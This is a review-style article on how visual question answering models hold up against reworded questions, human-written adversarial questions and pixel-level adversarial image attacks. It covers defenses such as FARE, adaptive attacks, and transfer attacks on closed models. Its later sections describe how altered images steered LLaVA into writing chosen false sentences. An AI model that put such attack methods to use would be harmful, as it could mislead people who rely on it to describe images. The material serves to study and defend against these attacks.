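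In e-UG, one part of the model chooses the answer, then a language model uses that answer, the question and the image features to write a justification. The justification therefore cannot have influenced the answer. It may still reflect the information used to choose the answer, but the benchmark does not test this, and Kayser and colleagues leave faithfulness to future work.

Automatic scores cannot replace human judges, because even the best of ten metrics had a correlation of only 0.293 with human ratings across the three datasets.

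Explanations can nevertheless help people notice mistakes. *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), which introduced PJ-X, reports an experiment in which people judged whether the model had answered a VQA-X question correctly. They were right 57.5 percent of the time without an explanation and 70.0 percent with the model's sentence and map. Even an unfaithful explanation can help, because a sentence that describes the wrong scene is a warning sign whether or not it played a part in the error.

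### Testing a suspected cause

In all these studies, a person can check that an output is wrong, and often that a written explanation misdescribes the picture. The cause of the error remains a conjecture until someone changes the suspected cause and observes the result, as Chefer and colleagues did by removing regions from unaltered images.

The same approach could work for attacks. Suppose an altered photograph changes the model's label for the guitar sentence, and a map suggests that the changes around the guitar are responsible. A researcher could restore the original pixels in that region, leave the rest altered, and run the model again. If the label returns to entailment, the changes around the guitar were necessary for the attack.

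As a control, the researcher also needs to restore a random region of the same size, because undoing any part of an attack may weaken it. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan's results with irrelevant and random image regions on VQA-CP show how much such a control can matter.

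## Do the models withstand rewording and questions written to defeat them?

A model that resists small pixel changes can still fail when someone asks the same question in different words. Replacing words automatically is a poor test of this because it so often changes the meaning, but people can reword a question quite reliably. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, collected human rewordings in a dataset called VQA-Rephrasings. They took 40,504 questions from the VQA v2 validation set, one for each photograph, and had crowdworkers write three rewordings of each question. The writers saw the original question and its answer, and their rewordings had to keep the same answer. Other workers then rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings, about 1 percent, as ungrammatical or as asking for something different, and writers replaced those.

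### Scoring four wordings together

With the original, each question has four wordings. The consensus score CS(k) is the share of all possible groups of k wordings in which the model gets every answer right. If the model answers c of n wordings correctly, then

CS(k) = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An answer counts as correct if it earns any VQA credit at all, so it only has to match one of the ten people's answers. Suppose that a model answers three of the four wordings correctly.

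| k | Groups of k wordings | Groups with every answer right | CS(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

CS(4), averaged over the dataset, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in all four wordings. The drop from CS(1) to CS(4) is a better sign of inconsistency than a low CS(4), which can occur even when wording makes no difference. For example, a model that got 40 percent of the questions right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording would score 40 percent at every k.

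All four models that Shah and colleagues tested had trouble with the rewordings. The VQA accuracy of the oldest, MUTAN, fell from 59.08 percent on the original questions to 46.87 percent on the rewordings. Pythia, part of the winning entry in the 2018 VQA competition, answered all four wordings correctly for only 39.49 percent of the questions.

As a remedy, the researchers proposed training the model to write a question that fits the photograph and its own answer, then answer that new question correctly. Many of the generated questions were not valid rewordings, and using them all lowered accuracy, so a filter keeps only those that the model answers correctly or that closely resemble the original. With this training, the CS(4) of a model called BAN rose from 39.87 to 48.18 percent, though its accuracy on the rewordings rose by less than one point.

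The size of the gain in CS(4) is uncertain. The four scores together determine how many questions a model got right in exactly four, three, two, one or none of the wordings. They imply that the retrained BAN answered 48 percent of the questions correctly in all four wordings, 32 percent in only some, and 20 percent in none. But the scores published for MUTAN imply a negative number of questions answered correctly in exactly two wordings, so at least one of those scores must be wrong. The scores for the other models that were not retrained may have the same problem.

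These models are long out of date, but newer ones can still be sensitive to wording. Llama 3.2 Vision changed many of its entailment labels when the instructions listed the labels in a different order.

### People try to defeat a model

For two datasets from 2021, people could ask any question they liked to try to make a model answer wrongly. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) describe one of them, AdVQA, in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*. They showed crowdworkers an MSCOCO photograph and had them question MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA competition, about it. Workers stopped when they believed the model had given a wrong answer or after at least ten attempts. Other people then checked that the answer was wrong and that the question could be answered from the picture but not without it. Finally, ten people answered each question that passed, with "unanswerable" as an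 option.

For *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) collected questions about pictures from the web in three rounds. Workers had up to five attempts to write a question that the model would answer wrongly. They judged for themselves whether the model was wrong, and then nine other people answered the question. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the models on the questions collected so far. In the third round, they added film frames and pictures posted by internet users.

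| | AdVQA | Adversarial VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model people tried to defeat | MoViE+MCAN | LXMERT, UNITER-base or UNITER-large, drawn at random |
| Test questions | 36,807 | About 26,400 |
| Human accuracy (%) | 89.01 | 78.15 |
| UNITER-large (%) | 29.66 | 20.55 |
| Best model trained only on other datasets (%) | 36.57 | 21.16 |
| Best model also trained on questions from the dataset (%) | 39.49 | 26.08 |

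UNITER-large scores about 74 percent on VQA v2, so the drop is large. Bad questions cannot explain most of it, because people still agree on the answers. Human accuracy on AdVQA is higher than the 80.78 percent that Sheng and colleagues report for VQA v2, perhaps because their checks removed ambiguous questions. Li, Lei and colleagues estimated human accuracy on Adversarial VQA by scoring one person's answer against the other nine.

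### Were the questions selected against one model?

The low scores are partly a result of how the researchers built the tests. Both test sets contain only questions that a model had already failed, so accuracy on them does not show how often a model fails when people try to defeat it. The collection records are a better measure of that. Workers on AdVQA submitted 208,932 questions, and checkers confirmed a failure for 36 percent of them. In Adversarial VQA, the confirmed rate was 38 percent. This is still a serious weakness, since workers on Adversarial VQA needed fewer than two attempts on average for each success, but it is much less severe than an accuracy of 20 or 30 percent suggests.

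Selection can also make a test unfairly hard for the model used to build it. The copy of MoViE+MCAN that the AdVQA workers had questioned scored 13.89 percent, while a second copy, with the same design but a different random starting point in training, scored 30.02 percent. To some extent, the workers had found quirks of the first copy. Sheng and colleagues say the gap may also exist because they used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best version of every model except the first copy.

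Their main reply is that all the models do poorly, so the questions must expose weaknesses of VQA models in general. Li, Lei and colleagues tried to avoid questions that expose only one model's weaknesses by drawing one of three models at random for each question. They also tested models that the workers had never questioned. BUTD, an older design, scored 19.71 percent, and ClipBERT, which processes images differently, scored 21.16 percent, about the same as the models the workers had questioned.

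These replies answer the objection about a single model, but the tested models may still share gaps that a model with different training would not have. All of them had learned from VQA v2, and most had to choose from its list of common answers. That list alone cannot explain the low scores, though, because a perfect model restricted to it could still reach 79.28 percent on Adversarial VQA.

Retraining on the collected questions did not help much with new ones. UNITER-base scored 20.17 percent on the third-round test before training on any adversarial questions, and 18.73 percent after training on the first two rounds. It improved, to 23.27 percent, only when its training data included third-round questions. The third round used new kinds of pictures, which may partly explain why training on the earlier rounds did not help.

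### Robustness or missing ability?

Many of these questions are difficult in themselves. "What brand is the TV?" requires reading a logo, which most of the tested models had no means of doing, so it is more than a rewording of a question they can answer. Among models without additional training, M4C scored highest on AdVQA, at 36.57 percent. It receives text recognized in the picture as a separate input, and several models without this input beat it on VQA v2.

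Li, Lei and colleagues sorted 900 of their questions by the skills they require, and a question could belong to several categories. About 30 percent involved counting, 21 percent relations between objects, 21 percent common sense, 19 percent small objects and 15 percent reading text. Sheng and colleagues likewise attribute models' failures to an inability to read and count, along with rare concepts and a bias toward the usual VQA v2 questions.

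A low score on these datasets is therefore strong evidence that a model lacks certain skills, but weaker evidence that it is unstable. A model that cannot count the birds in a picture, for example, fails consistently. VQA-Rephrasings measures robustness more directly because the model has to answer the same question in different wordings. The adversarial questions show how quickly an ordinary person can find the limits of a model with a high VQA v2 score.

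### Nine tests at once

Li, Gan and Liu (2020) tested models on nine VQA-based benchmarks in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*. They compared earlier methods built for one benchmark with the pretrained fused model UNITER, and with UNITER trained further with their own method, MANGO. The table shows percentages. Higher is better except for IV-VQA and CV-VQA, which measure inconsistent answers.

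| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier method | UNITER-large | With MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Rephrasings | Rewordings | 56.59 | 67.64 | 68.33 |
| VQA-LOL Compose | Yes-or-no questions joined by logic | 48.99 | 58.60 | 59.45 |
| VQA-LOL Supplement | Similar questions made by rules | 50.54 | 55.95 | 60.50 |
| VQA-Introspect | A question paired with one about what is visible | 50.05 | 57.64 | 62.14 |
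| GQA | Rule-made questions that require reasoning | 63.17 | 60.30 | 61.10 |
| IV-VQA | An irrelevant object removed from the picture | 7.53 | 8.20 | 6.69 |
| CV-VQA | A counted object removed from the picture | 78.44 | 36.66 | 35.52 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Different common answers in training and test | 69.52 | 50.98 | 52.76 |
| GQA-OOD | The same idea, applied to GQA | 52.70 | 53.65 | 56.40 |

MANGO improved UNITER-large on all nine benchmarks and set a new record on seven. But UNITER-large without MANGO had already beaten the earlier method on six of those seven. On VQA-Rephrasings, MANGO contributed only 0.69 of the 11.74 points gained over the previous record. Most of the progress came from large-scale pretraining, as Li, Gan and Liu note when they find that ordinary fine-tuning already gives better robustness than many specialized methods. The exceptions are GQA-OOD, where MANGO contributed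 2.75 of the 3.70 points gained, and IV-VQA, where UNITER-large without MANGO did worse than the earlier method.

Pretraining also made the answers more consistent. By the same calculation as for BAN, UNITER-large answered 24 percent of questions correctly in only some wordings, and 22 percent with MANGO, compared with 32 percent for the retrained BAN.

VQA-Introspect pairs main questions, such as "Is it winter?", with simpler ones, such as "Is there snow on the ground?". The pairs reveal inconsistencies that accuracy on single questions would miss. The smaller UNITER-base answered 73.33 percent of the main questions correctly, but in more than a fifth of those cases it got the simpler question wrong. In such cases, the model may have relied on a language prior for the main answer, or on some other clue in the picture.

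The combined questions in VQA-LOL were even harder. UNITER-base scored 50 percent on the Supplement version, no better than chance. The length of the questions probably contributed, because they average about 15 words, while the training questions average about six.

In one of the two tests with edited pictures, UNITER-large changed about 8 percent of its answers when an irrelevant object was removed. In the other, the removed object was one the question asked it to count, so the correct number changed too, and the model's answers were inconsistent in about 37 percent of cases. None of the nine benchmarks tests ordinary corruption such as blur, poor lighting or heavy compression, so a good average across them is no evidence that a model can handle a poor-quality photograph.

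### Noise during training

MANGO builds on an earlier method, VILLA, by Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*. Both make training harder by adding noise to a model's embeddings. Write v for the image features, w for the word embeddings and L for the loss. VILLA trains the model to minimize

L(v, w) + max L(v + δ, w) + max L(v, w + η), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and ‖η‖ ≤ ε,

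plus a term that keeps the predicted probabilities similar with and without the noise. It uses PGD to find noise δ and η that increases the loss as much as possible, changing the image features or the word embeddings but not both at once.

MANGO replaces this search with a small neural network that turns random numbers into harmful noise. This network learns to increase the main model's loss while the main model learns to reduce it. MANGO also hides random image regions and inserts blank tokens into the questions, which helps the model handle longer ones.

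The blank tokens may matter as much as the adversarial noise. On VQA-LOL Supplement, UNITER-base scored 52.95 percent with learned noise on the words and 56.54 percent when the researchers added blank tokens. With plain random noise it scored 54.59 percent, higher than with learned noise alone, although Li, Gan and Liu say learned noise was better in every case.

Gan and colleagues report that VILLA set new records on six tasks, including VQA, visual entailment and retrieval. On VQA, it raised UNITER-large from 74.02 to 74.87 percent. MANGO raised UNITER-base from 78.44 to 78.87 percent on visual entailment. All of these results are on unchanged inputs, and Gan and colleagues state that their goal was to improve performance on the tasks, not to produce adversarial images.

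Neither method's results show that a model can resist a deliberate attack. The benchmarks contain human rewordings, combined questions and edited pictures, but none was computed to mislead the model under test. The training may not protect against such attacks either, because it limits the size of the noise in the embeddings, while an attacker's limit applies to changes in the pixels. UNITER receives its image features from a separate object detector that the training leaves unchanged. A pixel change of 2/255 might disturb the detector's output more than the training noise did, or in a direction the model never encountered. Li, Gan and Liu say they did not study adversarial robustness and name it as the natural next step.

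VILLA made almost no difference on questions written by people. VILLA-large scored 28.59 percent on AdVQA, compared with 29.66 percent for UNITER-large, and 20.42 percent on Adversarial VQA, compared with 20.55 percent. Li, Lei and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because noise in the embeddings hardly changes the kinds of questions and objects a model sees in training. The noise gives a model no practice at counting small objects, for example, if the original questions rarely require it.

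## What do VQA scores under attack say about current generative models?

A generative model such as LLaVA writes its answer one token at a time, which changes what an attack aims for and how researchers recognize a failure. For a photograph x, a question q and a correct answer with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the usual attack looks for the change δ within the budget that maximizes

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x + δ, q).

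This makes one wording of the answer less probable. The model may then give a false answer, the same answer in other words, or no answer at all.

### Scoring an answer in free text

Suppose ten people see the photograph of the man with the guitar and answer "What is the man playing?" Eight write "guitar" and two write "music". The table shows how standard VQA accuracy would score some possible responses to the altered photograph.

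| Response | VQA accuracy | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| guitar | 100% | Yes |
| music | 67% | Yes, but vague |
| acoustic guitar | 0% | Yes, if the guitar is acoustic |
| The man is playing a guitar | 0% | Yes |
| Maybe | 0% | It doesn't answer the question |
| I can't tell what he is playing | 0% | It doesn't answer the question |
| violin | 0% | No |

Five of the responses score zero, although only one names the wrong instrument. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions correctly before an attack. Afterwards, 40 answers are unchanged, 20 are correct but worded differently, 10 are refusals and 30 are false. Exact matching gives the attack a success rate of 60 percent. The rate falls to 40 percent if the reworded answers are accepted as correct, and to 30 percent if refusals don't count as successes either. Whether they should count depends on the use. Someone who relies on the model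 to describe pictures would probably prefer a refusal to a false answer.

Researchers can reduce the wording problem by asking for short answers, but an attack may also make the model ignore that instruction. Another option is to have a second model judge whether each response is correct. If the judge rejects a share r of the right answers and accepts a share w of the wrong ones, a model with true accuracy a gets a measured accuracy of

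w + a(1 − r − w).

If the judge rejects 5 percent of correct answers and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones, a true fall in accuracy from 100 to 60 percent is measured as a fall from 95 to 61 percent, or 34 points instead of 40. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same before and after the attack. A judge that sees the altered photograph might also be misled by it, so it is safer to give the judge only the question, the human answers and the response.

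### OpenFlamingo and LLaVA under small image changes

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model that combines CLIP's image encoder with the language model MPT-7B. They had full access to the model and ran 500 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table shows the results on 1,000 items from each dataset, with no worked examples in the prompt. OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge, and VizWiz contains photographs and questions from blind people. The two captioning tasks are scored with CIDEr, which can exceed 100.

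| Test | Unchanged images | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA (accuracy, %) | 34.72 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| VizWiz (accuracy, %) | 17.94 | 3.05 | 2.06 |
| MSCOCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30K captions (CIDEr) | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |

As a baseline for these caption scores, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human captions among MSCOCO photographs and got an average CIDEr of 3.01. The model's captions at 4/255 scored lower, so they matched the photographs less well than captions written for other pictures. Even when the model was given four worked examples with images, its accuracy on OK-VQA fell from 32.92 to 1.86 percent at 1/255.

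A refusal can earn credit on VizWiz, because often at least one of the ten human answers to a question is "unanswerable". For this reason, Schlarmann and Hein usually attacked one of the other answers. This may have pushed some responses toward "unanswerable", which would make the model look slightly more robust than it was.

In *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the same two researchers and others repeated the experiment with a stronger attack and a better model. They tested OpenFlamingo and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, attacking 500 images per dataset and measuring clean accuracy on all available items. On VQA v2, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 74.5 percent on unchanged images to 2.9 percent at 2/255 and 0.0 percent at 4/255. OpenFlamingo's fell from 48.5 percent to 1.8 and 0.0 percent.

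These scores are lower than a model would get from the question alone. The question-only network of Goyal and colleagues, for example, scored 43.01 percent on VQA v2. So the attack both removes visual information and misleads the model on questions it would often have guessed correctly without the image.

Part of the explanation is how the attack works. It tries the five most common human answers in turn and stops once the model's response earns no credit. If the response still earns credit after all five, the attack steers the model toward replying "Maybe" or "Word". Neither reply is a false statement about the photograph, but both normally score zero. Schlarmann and colleagues do not report how many failures ended this way. An accuracy of 0.0 percent therefore shows that an attacker with full access can prevent almost every answer that would earn credit, which is a weaker result than making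 the model state a falsehood each time.

Their targeted test comes closer to that stronger result, although it uses captions instead of VQA. They chose six false or harmful sentences, such as a warning about a market crash, and tried to make LLaVA produce each of them for 25 images. The attack succeeded in all 150 cases, even at 2/255. This success rate required a long search. With 500 steps instead of 10,000, it was 59.3 percent at 2/255. In the earlier OpenFlamingo study, 10 steps on 100 images cut the CIDEr score to 38.57 but never produced the chosen sentence, while 5,000 steps produced it for 83 percent of the images. Researchers who used only 10 steps could therefore have wrongly concluded that attackers cannot control what the model writes.

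Both papers also show pairs of original and altered photographs with the model's captions. These are illustrations, and some were chosen because the attack succeeded. The tests on hundreds of items are the evidence for how often the attacks work.

### Retraining the image encoder

*Robust CLIP* also introduces a defense called FARE, which retrains only CLIP's image encoder. Write φ for the encoder being trained, φ₀ for the original, and z for any version of image x within the budget ε. Training minimizes the average over all images of

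max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², for ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

PGD searches for the altered image whose embedding is farthest from the original embedding of x, and training then moves that embedding closer to the original. If this worked perfectly, the new encoder would give every altered image the embedding that the original encoder gives x, and the language model would receive the same input. This is why the new encoder can replace the old one in LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. The training takes about 0.2 percent of the computation used to train CLIP.

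Measurements of the embeddings show that the method does roughly this. On 500 images, an attack at 4/255 moved the original encoder's embeddings by an average squared distance of 903.8. With FARE trained at 4/255, the embeddings of the attacked images were only 81.9 from the original ones. But FARE also moved the embeddings of unchanged images by 47.6, and this shift causes the loss in clean accuracy.

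The next table shows scores with and without an attack. TeCoA is an older defense that trains the encoder to match altered images with the names of the objects they show. The number after each defense is its training budget, so FARE-4 was trained at 4/255.

| Model | Encoder | VQA v2, clean (%) | VQA v2, 2/255 | VQA v2, 4/255 | MSCOCO CIDEr, clean | MSCOCO CIDEr, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
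| OpenFlamingo | Original CLIP | 48.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 1.1 |
| OpenFlamingo | FARE-4 | 46.1 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 74.1 | 22.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Original CLIP | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | TeCoA-4 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FARE-2 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FARE-4 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 | 102.4 | 40.9 |

With 500 images, the attacked VQA scores have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 are practically equal under attack on VQA v2. FARE-4 does better on the unchanged VQA v2 images, where it loses 6.2 points and TeCoA-4 loses 11.3.

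Blocking a particular sentence is evidently much easier than keeping the answers correct. FARE-4 blocked all 150 attempts at either budget to make the model output a chosen sentence, and FARE-2 failed to block three at 4/255. But an attempt counted as a success only if the exact sentence appeared in the output, and LLaVA with FARE-4 still lost more than half of its VQA accuracy at 4/255.

FARE reduces performance on clean images more when the task depends on fine detail. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the picture, FARE-4 lowered LLaVA's clean accuracy by about a quarter, from 37.1 to 27.6 percent. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, the score fell from 84.5 to 76.3. In one printed example of this loss, LLaVA with the original encoder described an unaltered photograph as showing people in a boat on a river, while with FARE-4 it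 described people pulling a sled.

Whether the protection is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. Let p be the share of images that someone has altered at 4/255. On VQA v2, FARE-4 gives higher average accuracy than the original encoder if

68.3(1 − p) + 30.5p > 74.5(1 − p),

that is, if p is above about 17 percent. For FARE-2, the threshold is about 11 percent. Few services would face attacks that often, so average accuracy alone is a weak argument for either encoder. The better argument is that an answer chosen by an attacker can do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

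### Newer defenses

FARE keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones so that existing models can use them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this limits how robust an encoder can become. They start from large encoders that other researchers trained on altered images and web captions, then train LLaVA around them. They report that, under strong attacks, this raises VQA accuracy by an average of 11.7 points and captioning by 28 CIDEr points compared with defenses like FARE. Also training the rest of the model on altered images adds 4.3 more points on VQA.

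The researchers chose the encoders by fitting a simple linear map from each one's embeddings to CLIP's and measuring how well the mapped encoder recognized altered images. Encoders trained on images and text did much better than smaller ones trained only on labeled photographs. This test lets researchers reject an unsuitable encoder before they train a whole generative model with it.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style model on altered images from the beginning, then trained LLaVA on altered images too. They report a gain of about 20 percent, presumably meaning percentage points, in VQA robustness over earlier defenses, and claim little or no loss on unchanged images. In their own test of image recognition on ImageNet, the new encoder scored 74.8 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for the original CLIP and 70.8 percent for FARE-4. Under attack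 at 4/255, the new encoder scored 60.0 percent, the original CLIP 0 percent and FARE-4 35.4 percent.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training method. The encoder in *Double Visual Defense* is larger than the one FARE started from and was trained on a different, web-scale dataset. The encoders that Malik and colleagues prefer also had far more training on altered images than FARE's two passes through ImageNet. Wang and colleagues estimate that such adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. FARE still requires less computation for someone who already has a working model.

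Both teams found that training LLaVA on altered images fails if the model keeps the ordinary CLIP encoder. Malik and colleagues saw accuracy fall on both clean and altered images, and Wang and colleagues describe their model as completely crashed. This is probably because the language model receives embeddings too distorted to learn much from. Increasing the language model's size doesn't appear to solve the problem either. Fox and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which neither this nor higher image resolution made open models more robust.

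Smaller refinements to the encoder bring smaller gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports tests at 8/255, where LLaVA fails almost completely with its original encoder. The paper's method, DAFT, beats FARE by 1.4 percent in average VQA accuracy and by 1.8 CIDEr points in captioning, but TeCoA is still the best on VizWiz. The VQA lead is too small to establish that DAFT is the better defense, unless the test used far more questions than *Robust CLIP* did.

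*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) also covers ordinary image corruption, which most studies of attacks leave out. It reports the drop in a model's caption score from the mildest to the most severe corruption, as a fraction of the score at the mildest level. This measures how quickly a model gets worse as corruption increases, but it leaves out any loss between clean images and the mildest level. A model with poor captions throughout could also appear very stable.

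### When the attack adapts to the defense

A weak attack can make a defense look stronger than it is. *Robust CLIP* compares its attack with the one from 2023 on 200 images. Against OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 at 4/255, the new attack lowered VQA accuracy to 21.4 percent, compared with 29.8 percent under the older one. In captioning, it lowered the CIDEr score to 21.7, compared with 55.6. The new attack took 40 minutes on average instead of over five hours, because it uses little computation on the easy images and concentrates on the rest.

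Malik and colleagues also tested a defense that needs no training, in which the user applies strong random transformations to each image before giving it to the model. LLaVA's accuracy under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models. But the attacker, who knew the model's parameters, did not know about the transformations. One who did could look for a change that survives many random versions of the image. Set-level Guidance Attack already does something similar with several image sizes. The result is encouraging for users who can keep the defense secret, but how well it works otherwise remains unknown.

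The defense by Tian and colleagues shows how much an adapted attack can matter. They suspect that attacks can easily pull an image toward function words such as "the" and "of", which carry little meaning. Their method, Function-word De-Attention, separately computes how strongly these words attend to each part of the image and subtracts the result from the ordinary attention. It lowers accuracy on unchanged retrieval inputs by less than one percentage point on average.

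The researchers tested it only on retrieval and visual grounding. In the adapted attack, they hide the function words while computing the image change, so that the change doesn't depend on those words. The table shows the percentage of attacks at 4/255 that put an altered Flickr30K photograph among the top results for a caption chosen in advance.

| Model | Ordinary attack, no defense | Ordinary attack, with defense | Adapted attack, no defense | Adapted attack, with defense |
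|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 16.09 | 13.70 | 80.92 | 75.80 |
| TCL | 81.11 | 58.64 | 81.63 | 86.24 |
| BLIP | 86.39 | 28.37 | 71.27 | 60.64 |

Tian and colleagues report average reductions in the attack success rate of 18, 13 and 53 percent for the three models. Averaging over several attacks is misleading, because an attacker can choose the one that works best. For BLIP, the highest success rate falls from 86.39 to 60.64 percent, a real improvement but much smaller than the one measured with the ordinary attack. For TCL, it rises. On Flickr30K, the adapted attack works better against the defended TCL than against the undefended one in at least three of the four comparisons.

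The benefit is also small when any wrong result counts as a successful attack. Adding the method to FARE on ALBEF lowered the success rate of PGD at 4/255 from 96.43 to 96.42 percent. The researchers expect the method to work with LLaVA and Qwen but did not test it on them. The transfer may be harder than they suggest, because LLaVA has no separate module in which words attend to the image. Llama 3.2 Vision has cross-attention layers and might be easier to start with.

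### Transfer and commercial models

All of these tests of generative models require full access to the model, which outsiders do not have for commercial models. The transfer test in *Robust CLIP* shows one way to attack a model without that access. Images altered at 4/255 to mislead OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score on MSCOCO from 115.5 on unchanged images to 25.5. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use different language models but the same image encoder. When LLaVA used the FARE-4 encoder instead, it scored 108.8 on the same altered images.

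Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that shared encoders make attacks possible even on closed models. Their results support this for a closed model that uses the same public encoder, but both models they tested were open. The high score with FARE-4 doesn't show that the new encoder resists transfer attacks in general, because nobody had computed the attack images against that encoder. FARE's encoders are public, so an attacker could use them as surrogates too.

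The evidence on commercial models is further from standard VQA. It includes the 2023 attacks on Bard and GPT-4V, and a test in which Li and colleagues usually got GPT-5 to reject altered pairs of photographs and captions. The test makes a controlled comparison with unaltered pairs, and it allows only "yes" or "no" answers, which avoids most of the problems of scoring free text. But the changed captions make the success rate hard to interpret.

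A controlled test would keep the question the same, alter only the photograph, and count refusals separately. It would also include random noise of the same size as the alteration, since a commercial system may resize or compress an image before passing it to the model. Without such a test, we cannot assume that GPT-5 or its successors would fail as badly as LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. The GPT-5 result still gives reason to doubt that commercial models are immune to these attacks.

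### Are VQA v2 and visual entailment still suitable?

Undefended models score so close to zero on VQA v2 under attack that their results no longer distinguish them. This limits the benchmark's usefulness more than high clean scores do. OpenFlamingo had already lost nearly all its accuracy on OK-VQA at a perturbation size of 1/255. Measuring the smallest perturbation that makes each answer fail would be more informative than testing every model at 4/255.

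Exposure to public test data is harder to rule out. VQA v2 has been available for years, and a model may have seen some of its questions and answers in training. This could raise the clean score and make the drop under attack look larger. It could not easily cause the fall to zero, though, because a model that had memorized answers from the wording of the questions would keep giving them when the image changed. Exposure also matters less when comparing FARE with the original encoder, because the rest of LLaVA is identical. Researchers could check how exposure affects the drop by running the same attack on new photographs with newly written questions.

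Visual entailment is still used with generative models. Pitta and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.2 Vision in a 2025 study, but did not include adversarial images. Schlarmann and colleagues used VQA and captioning for their attacks, as did *Robust-LLaVA*. In POPE, as in entailment, the model judges a claim about the picture, but POPE has no neutral answer, and *Robust CLIP* reports POPE scores only for unchanged images.

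Entailment would solve some of the scoring problems, because the model only has to write one of three labels and can answer "neutral" when the picture doesn't settle the matter. But before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 Vision's labels were so unstable that a change under attack would mean little. The fine-tuned version would be better to test, provided the test uses the corrected labels and leaves the hypotheses unchanged.
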